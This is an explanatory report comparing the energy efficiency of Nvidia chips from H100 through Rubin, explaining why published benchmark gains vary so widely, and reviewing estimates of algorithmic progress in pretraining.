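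Increasing the batch size improves efficiency less once the chip is fully busy. On one B200, Qwen 3 Coder 30B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, approached that point at a batch size of about 512. DeepSeek R1, a much larger model running on eight B200s, was still becoming more efficient at the largest batch that fitted in memory.

Long answers reduce the batch size, the number of requests a GPU can serve at once, because their caches fill its memory. In ordinary conversation, one B200 could serve a batch of 512 requests to Qwen 3 32B and used 0.151 joules per token. When the same model reasoned through graduate-level science questions, its answers averaged 7,035 tokens instead of 627. Only 128 requests fit in memory, and energy per token rose to 0.312 joules. Conversation at a batch size of 128 used 0.209 joules per token, so the smaller batch raised energy per token by a factor of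 1.4 and the longer text by a factor of 1.5.

Whether shorter numbers save energy also depends on batch size. At batch sizes of 8 to 16, the 8-bit versions of models used more energy than the 16-bit versions in all seven of Chung and colleagues' comparisons, with a median of 30% more. Converting numbers between formats takes extra work, and small batches leave the faster arithmetic units underused. At batch sizes of 65 to 256, the 8-bit versions used less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons. The median saving was only 11%, equivalent to about 12% more measured work per joule, even though halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's rating.

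The rest of the server can also slow a GPU down. For models that take images or video as input, the CPU sometimes prepared the data too slowly to keep the GPU busy. A faster GPU in such a server would mainly add idle time.

### When two H100s use less energy than one B200

In one of the comparisons the B200 lost, two H100s served Qwen 3 30B A3B Thinking with less energy per token than one B200 under the 50-millisecond limit. Qwen 3 30B A3B Thinking is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

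This result is the opposite of what the chips' ratings suggest. Two H100s have a combined 16-bit rating of 1,980 TFLOP/s, compared with 2,250 for one B200. They also have less total memory bandwidth and a combined power limit that is 400 watts higher. But splitting the work across two chips shortened each step, which left time for a larger batch. The pair of H100s could run a batch size of 128 within the time limit, while the best B200 configuration had a batch size of 64.

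If both systems ran exactly at the limit, each would complete 20 steps per second. The B200 would generate 1,280 tokens per second and the two H100s 2,560. The H100s would use less energy per token unless they drew more than twice the B200's power. Chung and colleagues tested only certain batch sizes, so the B200 may have narrowly failed to meet the limit at the next size up.

The size of the H100s' advantage is unclear. Chung and colleagues write that the pair used 53% less energy than the B200, which would mean that the B200 used 113% more. That contradicts their overall range, in which the B200 used at most 53% more. If the range is right, the H100s used at most 35% less.

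With looser limits, the B200 again used less energy than the H100 because it could use larger batches. At a fixed batch size, adding more B200s raised energy per token in every case, because the chips had to exchange data and each did less work.

Adding a second chip saves energy when a model nearly fills the memory of the first. One H100 can hold GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, but has room for a batch of only 64. Two can handle a batch of 2,048, which cut the lowest achievable energy per token by 68%. A single B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory and can handle a batch of 3,072, so a second one brings no saving.

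Memory probably also explains the B200's best result, the 82% saving on Qwen 3 235B A22B Thinking. At two bytes per parameter, this model takes up 470 of the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight H100s, which leaves little room for caches. Eight B200s have 1,440 gigabytes.

### Context length and tokens per joule

Chen and colleagues calculated how the gain from H100 to B200 depends on the context window, the maximum length of text that the system allows for each request. (The W in their title stands for this window.) They ran no new experiments. Their main example is Llama 3.1 70B, spread over eight chips, and the calculation rests on two relations:

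time per step = time to read the parameters + requests × time to read one cache

tokens per joule = requests ÷ (time per step × power)

All requests share the first term, which is 6.72 milliseconds on the H100s and 2.95 on the B200s. If the window doubles, each cache can be twice as long, so only half as many requests fit in memory. The chips still read the same total amount of cache, so a step takes as long as before but produces half as many tokens. Power changes little, so tokens per joule roughly halve.

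| Context window (tokens) | Requests that fit, H100 | Requests that fit, B200 | Power per H100 (W) | Power per B200 (W) | B200 gain in tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 256 | 671 | 593 | 857 | 1.75× |
| 16,000 | 64 | 167 | 557 | 838 | 1.68× |
| 64,000 | 16 | 41 | 435 | 735 | 1.49× |
| 128,000 | 8 | 20 | 369 | 630 | 1.48× |

Chen and colleagues say that tokens per joule halve exactly each time the context window doubles, but their figures depart from this at long windows, where power falls noticeably. The window doubles six times between 2,000 and 128,000 tokens, so exact halving would cut tokens per joule 64-fold. Their figures show a 40-fold drop.

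Only the H100's power figures come from measurements. Chen and colleagues found no published data on how the B200's power varies with the number of requests, so they assumed that it draws the same fractions of its limit as the H100, from 43% with one request to 86% in a large batch. They projected the H200's and GB200's power the same way, and modeled every chip's speed, including the H100's, from its memory and arithmetic limits. They give the B200's absolute figures an uncertainty of ±20%. The finding that the B200's lead narrows at long windows depends on its assumed idle power, and the overall gain of about 1.7 does not independently confirm the measured 1.5.

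The gain also depends on how much cache fits in memory. In one calculation for a window of 8,000 tokens, the H100s can hold 128 requests and the B200's gain is 1.7. In another, the H100s can hold only 22 and the gain is 2.8. With Llama 3.1 405B, eight H100s have room for one request and eight B200s have room for 17, so the calculated gain is 24.

The absolute figures for tokens per joule look about eight times too high, because Chen and colleagues appear to have divided the output of eight chips by the power of one. In one case, they list 2,716 tokens per second and 7.41 tokens per joule, which implies 367 watts, their figure for a single H100. The error would cancel in comparisons between the chips, since both chips are used in groups of eight.

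The calculation also omits the energy used to read prompts. According to Chen and colleagues, *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that energy per token on an H100 roughly tripled as prompts grew from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens.

Operators can avoid some of the extra energy use of long context windows without buying new chips. In a record of requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud, 89% fit within 4,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues calculate that sending short requests to a separate group of servers with a short window would yield about 2.5 times as many tokens per joule on H100s. Combining this with a move to B200s would yield 4.25 times as many.

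### B200 and B300

Zand, Nguyen and Runesha found in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) that the B300 is often slower than its predecessor, the B200. They tested both chips in eight-GPU servers on two computing clusters. Their B300s had a power limit of 1,100 watts, while the version in the earlier table of ratings has a limit of 1,400 watts. The table below shows their results for image-recognition models using 16-bit numbers.

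| Model | B300 speed relative to B200 | Share of power limit, B200 | Share of power limit, B300 | Images per joule, B200 | Images per joule, B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | 1.21× | 97% | 95% | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.85× | 65% | 57% | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.32× | 80% | 53% | 17.3 | 7.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.18× | 76% | 36% | 8.8 | 2.9 |

The efficiencies for EfficientNet-B4 are speed divided by power, and Zand and colleagues report the others. They ran each image test once and sampled the power of one GPU in eight. Repeat checks differed by 2–4%, far less than the gaps for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Base.

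ViT-Large consists mainly of a few large matrix multiplications, which keep either chip busy. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Base are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image, and they run as a long series of small GPU programs called kernels. Zand and colleagues infer from the B300's low power draw that it is idle between kernels. Low power alone does not prove this, since an H100 generating a single answer also draws only 43% of its limit. But a shortage of memory bandwidth is an unlikely cause, because the B300 has about as much bandwidth as the B200.

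The researchers kept the images in GPU memory throughout, so slow data loading cannot be the cause. The server's processor may launch kernels too slowly, or Nvidia's convolution software may not yet suit the new chip. Zand and colleagues describe a test that could distinguish between these explanations, but they had not run it. The problem also occurred outside convolutional networks. When they trained a weather model based on a three-dimensional vision transformer, the B200 processed 8.3 samples per second and the B300 only 1.0.

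Software updates could fix such problems, but not the B300's weakness in 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia cut the rated 64-bit speed from about 37 TFLOP/s per chip to 1.25 TFLOP/s. The main routine of Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that simulates materials, ran 16 times slower on the B300.

For language models, Zand and colleagues report speed but not energy. With Llama 3 70B, the B200 generated 24–27% more tokens per second than the B300, so the B300 would have to draw about 20% less power to generate as many tokens per joule. Software differences also affect these results. One B300 server running a development version of vLLM took 2.1 times as long to produce the first token from Llama 3 8B as another B300 server running a production version.

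With 8-bit numbers, the B300 ran Llama 3 8B 19% faster than the B200, but the B200 was even faster with 16-bit numbers. Zand and colleagues could not test 4-bit numbers, the format in which the B300's rating improved most, because vLLM could not load the 4-bit versions of the models.

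## Rubin and Blackwell Ultra: why published gains run from 2 to 30 times

Nvidia's Rubin followed the B300, or Blackwell Ultra, in 2026. Rubin's dense ratings are 1.6 to 3.5 times the B300's, depending on the number format, but its published test results range from 1.4 to 67 times the B300's. Most compare the GB300 NVL72, a rack that links 72 B300 chips, with the Vera Rubin NVL72, which links 72 Rubin chips. The results differ mainly because the tests ran different workloads, divided the output by different things (chips, watts or dollars) and required different response speeds.

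### MLPerf and AgentX

MLCommons, an industry consortium, organises MLPerf, a family of public tests in which companies enter their own systems. MLPerf Training measures how fast a system trains a model to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system runs finished models. In MLPerf Endpoints, systems serve AI agents, programs in which a model works through many steps and calls tools such as a code editor.

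SemiAnalysis's agent test, AgentX, replays 393 recordings of the firm's own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). Agents accumulate long histories and write little at each step. In the tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 tokens of output.

The August article announcing AgentX had no Rubin results. The table includes two results that SemiAnalysis published later, as reported by the news outlet Asianet Newsable.

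| Rubin's gain over GB300 | Workload | Unit | Date (2026) | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× to 2× | Seven models, MLPerf Training v6.1 | Training speed per chip | November | Nvidia, from MLPerf entries |
| Up to 2.5× | DeepSeek-R1, MLPerf Inference v6.1 | Throughput | September | Nvidia, preview entry |
| Up to 3.7× | Qwen3-VL, MLPerf Inference v6.1 | Throughput | September | Nvidia, preview entry |
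| More than 10× | Agents on Kimi K3, MLPerf Endpoints v1.0 | Throughput per kilowatt | November | Nvidia, provisional entry |
| Up to 30× | AgentX on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Throughput per megawatt | August | Nvidia's own test |
| 1.39× | AgentX | Modelled yearly revenue per gigawatt | September | SemiAnalysis |
| Up to 67× | AgentX at 170 tokens per second | Throughput per unit of total cost | September | SemiAnalysis |

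### Training results per chip and per watt

Nvidia (2026) compared Rubin and Blackwell Ultra at equal chip counts and listed the MLPerf entry numbers for each ratio. In the largest comparison, 1,024 Rubin chips trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, to the target quality in 4.14 minutes. The same number of Blackwell Ultra chips (B300s) took 8.03 minutes.

These ratios are per chip, and a Rubin chip has a higher power limit than a B300. The last two columns below divide each gain by the ratio of Rubin's power limit to the B300's 1,400 watts, with one column for each of the two settings reported for Rubin.

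| Model | Chips | Gain per chip | Gain per watt, Rubin at 2,300 W | Gain per watt, Rubin at 1,800 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 1,024 | 2.0× | 1.2× | 1.6× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 1.6× | 0.97× | 1.2× |
| gpt-oss 20B | 64 | 1.6× | 0.97× | 1.2× |
| Llama 2 70B (fine-tuning) | 72 | 1.5× | 0.91× | 1.2× |
| FLUX.1 (images) | 72 | 1.5× | 0.91× | 1.2× |
| Qwen3.5 397B (reinforcement learning) | 64 | 1.4× | 0.85× | 1.1× |
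| DLRMv4 (recommendations) | 128 | 1.4× | 0.85× | 1.1× |

At the higher setting, performance per watt falls slightly in six of the seven tests. Power limits only approximate measured energy, but the result fits the data sheets, where 16-bit performance per watt barely changed from the B300 to Rubin. Nvidia had promised more on an earlier page about its Rubin racks, which advertised up to four times the training performance of Blackwell.

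Rubin's gain in reinforcement learning was surprisingly low, at 1.4 times per chip. During reinforcement learning a model writes many answers for scoring, so much of the work is inference, where Rubin's reported gains are larger.

It is also unclear how Rubin performs in very large training runs. *MLPerf Training v6.1*, an article on the German hardware site Hardwareluxx, lists a largest entry of 1,024 chips for Rubin and 10,240 for the GB300.

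### Total throughput against speed per user

In inference, larger batches raise total throughput but slow each user's answer. Testers measure this trade-off by repeating a run with more and more simultaneous users and plotting total throughput against interactivity, the number of tokens per second each user receives.

As in Chen and colleagues' calculation, suppose that a step takes a fixed time *a* to read the parameters plus a time *b* for each of *n* users. Each step writes one token per user, so

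speed per user = 1 ÷ (a + b × n)

total throughput = n ÷ (a + b × n) = (1 − a × speed per user) ÷ b

Total throughput falls in a straight line as speed rises. It approaches its maximum of 1/b when the system serves very many users slowly. It reaches zero at a speed of 1/a, because even a single user has to wait for the parameters.

In an invented example, an old system has a maximum throughput of 1,000,000 tokens per second per megawatt and a maximum speed of 100 tokens per second per user. A new system has twice the maximum throughput and a maximum speed of 240 tokens per second per user.

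| Speed per user (tokens per second) | Old system (thousand tokens per second per MW) | New system (thousand tokens per second per MW) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 940 | 1,950 | 2.1 |
| 24 | 760 | 1,800 | 2.4 |
| 48 | 520 | 1,600 | 3.1 |
| 72 | 280 | 1,400 | 5.0 |
| 84 | 160 | 1,300 | 8.1 |
| 96 | 40 | 1,200 | 30 |
| 120 | Impossible | 1,000 | None |

At 96 tokens per second, the new system has lost 40% of its maximum throughput and the old one has lost 96%. The ratio is 30 because the old system has so little throughput left. At 98 tokens per second, the ratio would be 59. Anyone who wants a large ratio can get one by picking a speed just below the old system's limit.

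### The same pattern in real measurements

In July, SemiAnalysis plotted such curves for Rubin using measurements by the cloud company CoreWeave. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compares them with the firm's own Blackwell results for the same model, DeepSeek R1, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Per megawatt, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens as the GB300 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times as many near 200. The lead then narrowed before reaching 5.4 times at 300, which Ibarra and colleagues call the GB300's "last, barely viable point". Only Rubin could serve the model at 350.

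Real curves are less regular than the invented ones, partly because operators divide a model among chips differently at different speeds. CoreWeave's measurements came from a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them.

Nvidia's 30-fold gain on AgentX applies at 160 tokens per second per user. The server hardware site ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia's slide at the Hot Chips conference showed the gain rising from 10-fold to as much as 30-fold as speed increased. SemiAnalysis's 67-fold gain applies at 170 tokens per second. It is based on cost instead of power, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but one would expect such a steep rise over 10 tokens per second near the GB300's limit.

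The MLPerf Endpoints result gives more detail about how its ratio was obtained. Both systems served Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at a rate of at least 50 tokens per second per user. The last two rows are calculated from the raw numbers in Nvidia (2026).

| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
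| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power (kW) | 100.9 | 60 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,294 | 46 |
| Tokens per second per kW | 410 | 37 |

The GB300 was handling only one request per chip, so it ran far below its capacity. It also ran somewhat faster than the required 50 tokens per second, and could probably have served more users at exactly that speed. In the same two runs, Rubin's gain is 11 times per kilowatt and 28 times per chip.

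The same reasoning explains how one test can show both a 39% gain in revenue and a 67-fold gain in throughput per unit of cost. In the invented example, an operator would not run the old system at 96 tokens per second. If customers paid the same price per token at every speed, the operator would run both systems slowly and earn about twice as much from the new one. SemiAnalysis's 39% compares Rubin with the strongest GB300 configuration, whereas the factor of 67 measures the GB300 at a single speed. The revenue figure also depends on assumed prices and workloads. Asianet Newsable reports a 42% gain in profit per gigawatt, but more than twice the profit on "key agentic workloads".

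### Software versions

A new chip looks better when it is compared with a chip running old software. CoreWeave reported that Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell, but the baseline was a GB200 rack, the generation before the GB300, running 2025 software. Ibarra and colleagues also find a gain of about 10 times over that baseline at 150 tokens per second. They find smaller gains over a GB300 running July 2026 software, about 2 times at 100 tokens per second and 4 times at 200.

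Software can produce inference gains of this size on the same chip. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026), which repeats Nvidia's claims, reports that the GB200 became up to five times as fast on low-latency work in four months. SemiAnalysis measured about 1,000 tokens per second on a B300 running DeepSeek R1 without three common optimisations. Spreading the model's sub-networks over many chips and using separate chips to read prompts and write answers raised this to about 8,000, and also having the model predict several tokens at a time raised it to 14,000.

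Training has less room for such improvements. Hardwareluxx puts the gain from software tuning at 20 to 85% for Nvidia's systems in the latest MLPerf round.

In training too, the size of the gain depends on which older chip Rubin is compared with. CoreWeave reports that Rubin trained DeepSeek-V3 at 2.7 times the speed of a GB200 system with the same number of chips, while Nvidia gives a factor of 2 over the GB300.

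### Number formats and chips per rack

Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, has no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic. In SemiAnalysis's tests, the best GB300 configuration had about 17 times the throughput of the best H100 configuration when both used 8-bit numbers, and 32 times when the GB300 switched to 4-bit numbers. Number format matters less when comparing the GB300 with Rubin, because both support 4-bit formats.

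The number of chips in a rack also affects comparisons with Hopper more than comparisons between these two racks. Nvidia's earlier servers link eight chips at full speed, while an NVL72 rack links 72, so each chip can hold fewer of a mixture-of-experts model's sub-networks and serve larger batches. SemiAnalysis compared GB200 racks with eight-chip B200 servers, which use nearly the same chips, and found that linking more chips gave up to 4.4 times the throughput per chip.

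### Units and preview results

Results per chip favour Rubin because each chip can draw more power. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* lists Nvidia's claimed gains of 2.5 to 3.7 times and power draws of 2,300 watts for Rubin and 1,400 watts for Blackwell Ultra. If both systems used the same number of chips, the gains per watt are 1.5 to 2.3 times.

Measures of throughput per megawatt also vary in what they include. SemiAnalysis usually divides output by the power of the chips that generate answers, but CoreWeave also counted the chips that process prompts, so Ibarra and colleagues recalculated the Blackwell results with both included. They assumed the same cooling overhead for both generations. Nvidia expects a data centre to need 1.25 watts for every watt of computing equipment with Blackwell and 1.1 with Rubin, and accounting for that difference would add about 14% to Rubin's gain.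 Some tests count only the tokens a model generates, while others also count its input. For the median AgentX request on DeepSeek V4 Pro, including the input multiplies the token count by more than 200.

Many of Rubin's results are preliminary. According to electrikman.ru's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026), the September entries were previews, a label for systems that customers cannot yet readily buy. When Nvidia published the Endpoints comparison, MLCommons had verified the GB300's result but not Rubin's. The thirtyfold figure was awaiting SemiAnalysis's review when Koparkar (2026) announced it in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*. These early results can overstate Rubin's gains, because Nvidia chooses which ones to publish first, or understate them, because Rubin's software is less mature than Blackwell's and will probably improve.

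### Nvidia's millionfold claim

Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* reports a million-fold gain in inference throughput per megawatt over six chip generations. If Rubin is the last of the six, the five steps between generations would have to average a gain of about 16 times each.

The chips' ratings account for only a small part of that. Rated performance per watt rose 37-fold from the V100 to Rubin. Before that, the 16-bit performance rating rose about sixfold from the P100 to the V100. If those two chips drew similar power, rated performance per watt rose about 220-fold from the P100 to Rubin. Software, larger racks and the choice of speed per user would have to supply the remaining factor of about 4,500.

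Nvidia reports gains of up to 50 times from Hopper to Blackwell Ultra on DeepSeek-R1, and up to 10 times from Blackwell to Rubin on Kimi K2. The gain from Hopper to Blackwell Ultra depends heavily on the model. On AgentX, Nvidia reports that the GB300's gain over the H200 is up to 15 times with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about 80 times with Kimi K3. At about 4.25 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 needs nearly 1,490 gigabytes of memory, more than the 1,128 gigabytes in an eight-chip H200 server. Quilici and colleagues add that developers have not concentrated on tuning Hopper's software for Kimi K3, so some of the 80-fold gain comes from that lack of tuning.

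Multiplying peak gains from successive steps also exaggerates the total. A third, still older system in the invented example could have a maximum throughput of 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt and a speed limit of about 42 tokens per second. At 40 tokens per second, the middle system produces 30 times as much as the oldest. At 96, the newest produces 30 times as much as the middle one, and the oldest cannot run at that speed. Multiplying the two peaks gives 900, but the newest system produces only 83 times as much as the oldest at 40 tokens per second, and only four times as much at very low speeds. If Nvidia's total combines peaks in this way, no single service became a million times more efficient.

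### Which figures to use in a forecast

For training, the MLPerf Training results are the most suitable, because each pair of systems trained the same model to the same quality. They support a gain of 1.4 to 2 times per chip over the GB300. For a forecast in which electricity is the limit, the gain per watt is the better measure, at roughly 0.85 to 1.6 times. Only the DeepSeek-V3 result reaches the top of that range, and only if Rubin ran at 1,800 watts. If the chips being replaced are GB200s, CoreWeave's gain of 1.9 to 2.7 times per chip is the better starting point.

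For inference, the forecast depends first on the speed per user. Ibarra and colleagues describe 150 tokens per second as about 50% faster than the "fast mode" that developers sell for frontier models, which puts fast mode at around 100. At that speed and below, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 with current software. MLPerf Inference results imply similar gains per watt, of 1.5 to 2.3 times. A factor of 2 is therefore reasonable for ordinary chat services.

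Agents with long histories may gain more. The 11-fold gain in MLPerf Endpoints could serve as a high scenario for very large models, but it needs verification and a comparison in which the GB300 handles more than one request per chip. The factors of 30 and 67 apply only to services that must run close to the GB300's maximum speed, and they should not be used to estimate the efficiency of a whole data centre.

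## Pretraining from 2012 to 2023: where the efficiency gains came from

The rated performance per watt of Nvidia's chips rose at most 37-fold from the V100 to Rubin. Estimates of the gain from better pretraining methods are much larger, including one of 22,000-fold for 2014 to 2023. Later experiments account for part of that gain and trace most of that part to two changes that help more in larger training runs. Developers with small budgets have therefore gained much less than those with large ones.

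### Image recognition: a 44-fold gain in seven years

AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, classified photographs better than any earlier program. Hernandez and Brown trained later image models and recorded how much computation each needed to match it. To do so, a model had to include the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This measure is called top-5 accuracy. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the computation required halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

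Training computation is the FLOP per pass through the training images multiplied by the number of passes. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as much computation per pass. GoogLeNet, which predates EfficientNet, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet but 2.6 times as much computation per pass, so it took 4.3 times less computation overall.

The 44-fold gain is sensitive to how AlexNet's developers trained the model. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the remaining 28 passes added only 0.3 percentage points. If training had stopped there, the measured gain would be 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to a model's parameters) for every model except AlexNet. This often made the newer models look two to four times as efficient as they otherwise would. They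 consider this fair because AlexNet's original settings already suited AlexNet-level accuracy, while developers had tuned the newer models for higher accuracy.

Progress was faster in machine translation, where a model from 2017 matched one from 2014 with 61 times less computation. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 25-fold efficiency gain they had measured on image classification up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs, and estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. This assumes that a gain measured on a model as small as AlexNet also applies to runs hundreds of thousands of times larger.

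### A scaling law with a time term

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, relies mostly on published test results because retraining a decade of language models would be expensive. It covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which the date, number of parameters, amount of training data and score are known. The tests measured how well each model predicted Wikipedia articles or text from Penn Treebank, an older collection drawn mainly from newspapers.

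The score was the loss. For each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A standard scaling law relates loss to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Training cannot reduce the loss below E, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from too few parameters, and the third is the error from too little data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these errors shrink.

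Ho and colleagues added time to this equation by replacing N and D with effective quantities that grow every year, even if the real ones stay the same:

effective parameters = N × e^(n × years)

effective data = D × e^(d × years)

Training computation is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at a rate of n + d per year, and the required computation halves every ln 2 ÷ (n + d) years. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score from the others. Their preferred version set E to zero because the data did not determine E well. It explained about 91% of the variation in the scores left out.

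The preprint gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The version Ho and colleagues later published at the NeurIPS conference still gives about 8 months, but with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. A 90% interval would normally be narrower than a 95% one, so the published estimate is much less certain than the preprint's.

| | Halving time | Equivalent gain per year |
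|---|---|---|
| Preprint, central estimate | 8.4 months | 2.7× |
| Preprint, 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 months | 1.8× to 6.4× |
| Published version, 90% interval | 2 to 22 months | 1.5× to 64× |

The 22,000-fold gain comes from extending the trend from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues warn that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Small changes in the halving time also change the total a lot. A 22,000-fold gain takes 14.4 halvings, or 9.4 years at 7.8 months each. That halving time is the median across the ten best versions of the equation. The preferred version's halving time of 8.4 months would give a gain of about 11,000-fold over the same 9.4 years.

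Over the same period, the physical computation used in training grew about a million-fold. Epoch AI, where several of the researchers worked, attributes 60–95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and more data, and 5–40% to better methods. The estimate for methods includes gains from better training text because the equation cannot separate the two.

A more important ambiguity is whether a better method saves the same share of computation in training runs of every size. Ho and colleagues assume that it does in their preferred equation. They also tried equations in which the exponents changed over time, so that newer methods could help large models more than small ones. These fitted almost as well, so the test scores cannot show which assumption is right.

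### Correlation between methods and budgets

The equation also assumes that every developer in a given year has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption biases the result if developers choose their budgets based partly on how good their methods are.

To show how, Whitfill simplifies the scaling law so that only data matters. Progress per year, in equivalent data, is then

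progress = (yearly fall in ln loss) ÷ β

If the best-funded developers, who have the most data, also have the best methods, their models perform well partly because of those methods. The fitted equation attributes the whole advantage to the data, so β is too large and the equation understates progress. The opposite error is also plausible, because a developer with better methods may need less data to beat its rivals and may not pay for more. Models with a lot of data then perform worse than expected, so β is too small and the equation overstates progress.

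Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and dataset sizes, with true progress set at 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% a year when better methods were paired with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they were paired with less (−0.5). The sizes of these errors depend on how much methods are assumed to differ between developers, and Whitfill advises against taking them too seriously.

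Some evidence suggests that the estimate is too high. Experiments that held methods fixed found β to be about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If bias caused the entire difference, the estimated rate of progress would be about nine times too high. Because the rate is exponential, correcting it would reduce a 22,000-fold gain to its ninth root, or about 3-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the studies differ in many other ways, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the sizes of the models in their data. A total gain of 3-fold also looks too low, because later experiments found a larger gain even for very small models.

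### Testing components one at a time

Experiments avoid this bias because the researcher decides how much computation each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues ran two kinds of experiments, including ablations, in which they replaced part of a modern model with an older equivalent and measured how much more computation the altered model needed to reach the same loss. The current version of their paper has smaller totals than the first version, which other authors still quote.

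They started with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current language models. It lets a model look back directly at every earlier token, and it replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which reads one token at a time and has to keep everything it has read in a fixed-size summary.

| Change | Gain in training computation |
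|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main operations instead of after them | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent, as the rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of each word's position | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, as the function applied within each layer | 1.17× |
| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
| Different schedules for the learning rate | Less than 1.05× |

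These gains are smaller than those developers reported when they introduced the methods, and they do not multiply when the methods are combined. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with older versions of four components. Based on the individual results, the modern Transformer should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, while multiplying all the separate gains gives 21.7.

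A likely reason is that a model's components are suited to one another. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting the engine of a Ford Model T into a modern car. The old engine would perform worse there than it did in the Model T, which makes the modern engine look like a bigger advance than it was. Some of the shortfall may also come from the measurement, because the combined figures are from curves fitted to many runs. In individual training runs, the gain from the retro to the modern Transformer was 2.7, much closer to 3.55, and the gain over the LSTM was 5.9.

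The ablations leave out several innovations that are hard to test in small models. For these, Gundlach and colleagues took estimated efficiency gains from other papers: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Multiplying 7.9 by all three gives about 76, far below 22,000.

### Gains that grow with the training budget

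The second kind of experiment explains much of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at eight sizes each, on the same web text and with equal tuning effort, and fitted a curve to each design's best results. The loss above an estimated floor of 1.9 was proportional to computation raised to the power of −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the Transformer. Ten times as much computation therefore reduced the loss above the floor by 14% for an LSTM and 19% for a Transformer.

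This small difference makes the gain depend on the budget. Let the loss above the floor be a × C^(−α) for the old method and b × C^(−β) for the new one, where C is the training computation. (Here α and β are exponents for computation, not for parameters and data.) The new method matches an old run of C FLOP with a smaller amount C′, which satisfies

b × C′^(−β) = a × C^(−α)

Solving for C′ gives

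C′ = (b ÷ a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

The compute-equivalent gain is C ÷ C′, so

gain = (a ÷ b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

The gain is the same at every size if the exponents are equal, and it grows with C if β is larger than α. With the measured exponents, 1 − α/β = 1 − 0.067/0.093 ≈ 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the old method's computation multiplies the gain by 10^0.28, or about 1.9.

The table shows the effect, assuming for illustration that the gain is 8 when the LSTM uses 10¹⁶ FLOP.

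| LSTM's computation (FLOP) | Transformer's computation for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 8 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 29 |
| 10²⁰ | 9.5 × 10¹⁷ | 105 |
| 10²² | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 380 |
| 10²⁴ | 7.3 × 10²⁰ | 1,400 |

No one improved either method between the first row and the last. Only the budget grew.

The gain rises faster with compute if C is the new method's budget. It is then proportional to C^(β/α − 1), or C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in C multiplies it by about 2.4. In the same example, a Transformer trained with 10²² FLOP would match an LSTM trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a gain of 3,800 instead of 380.

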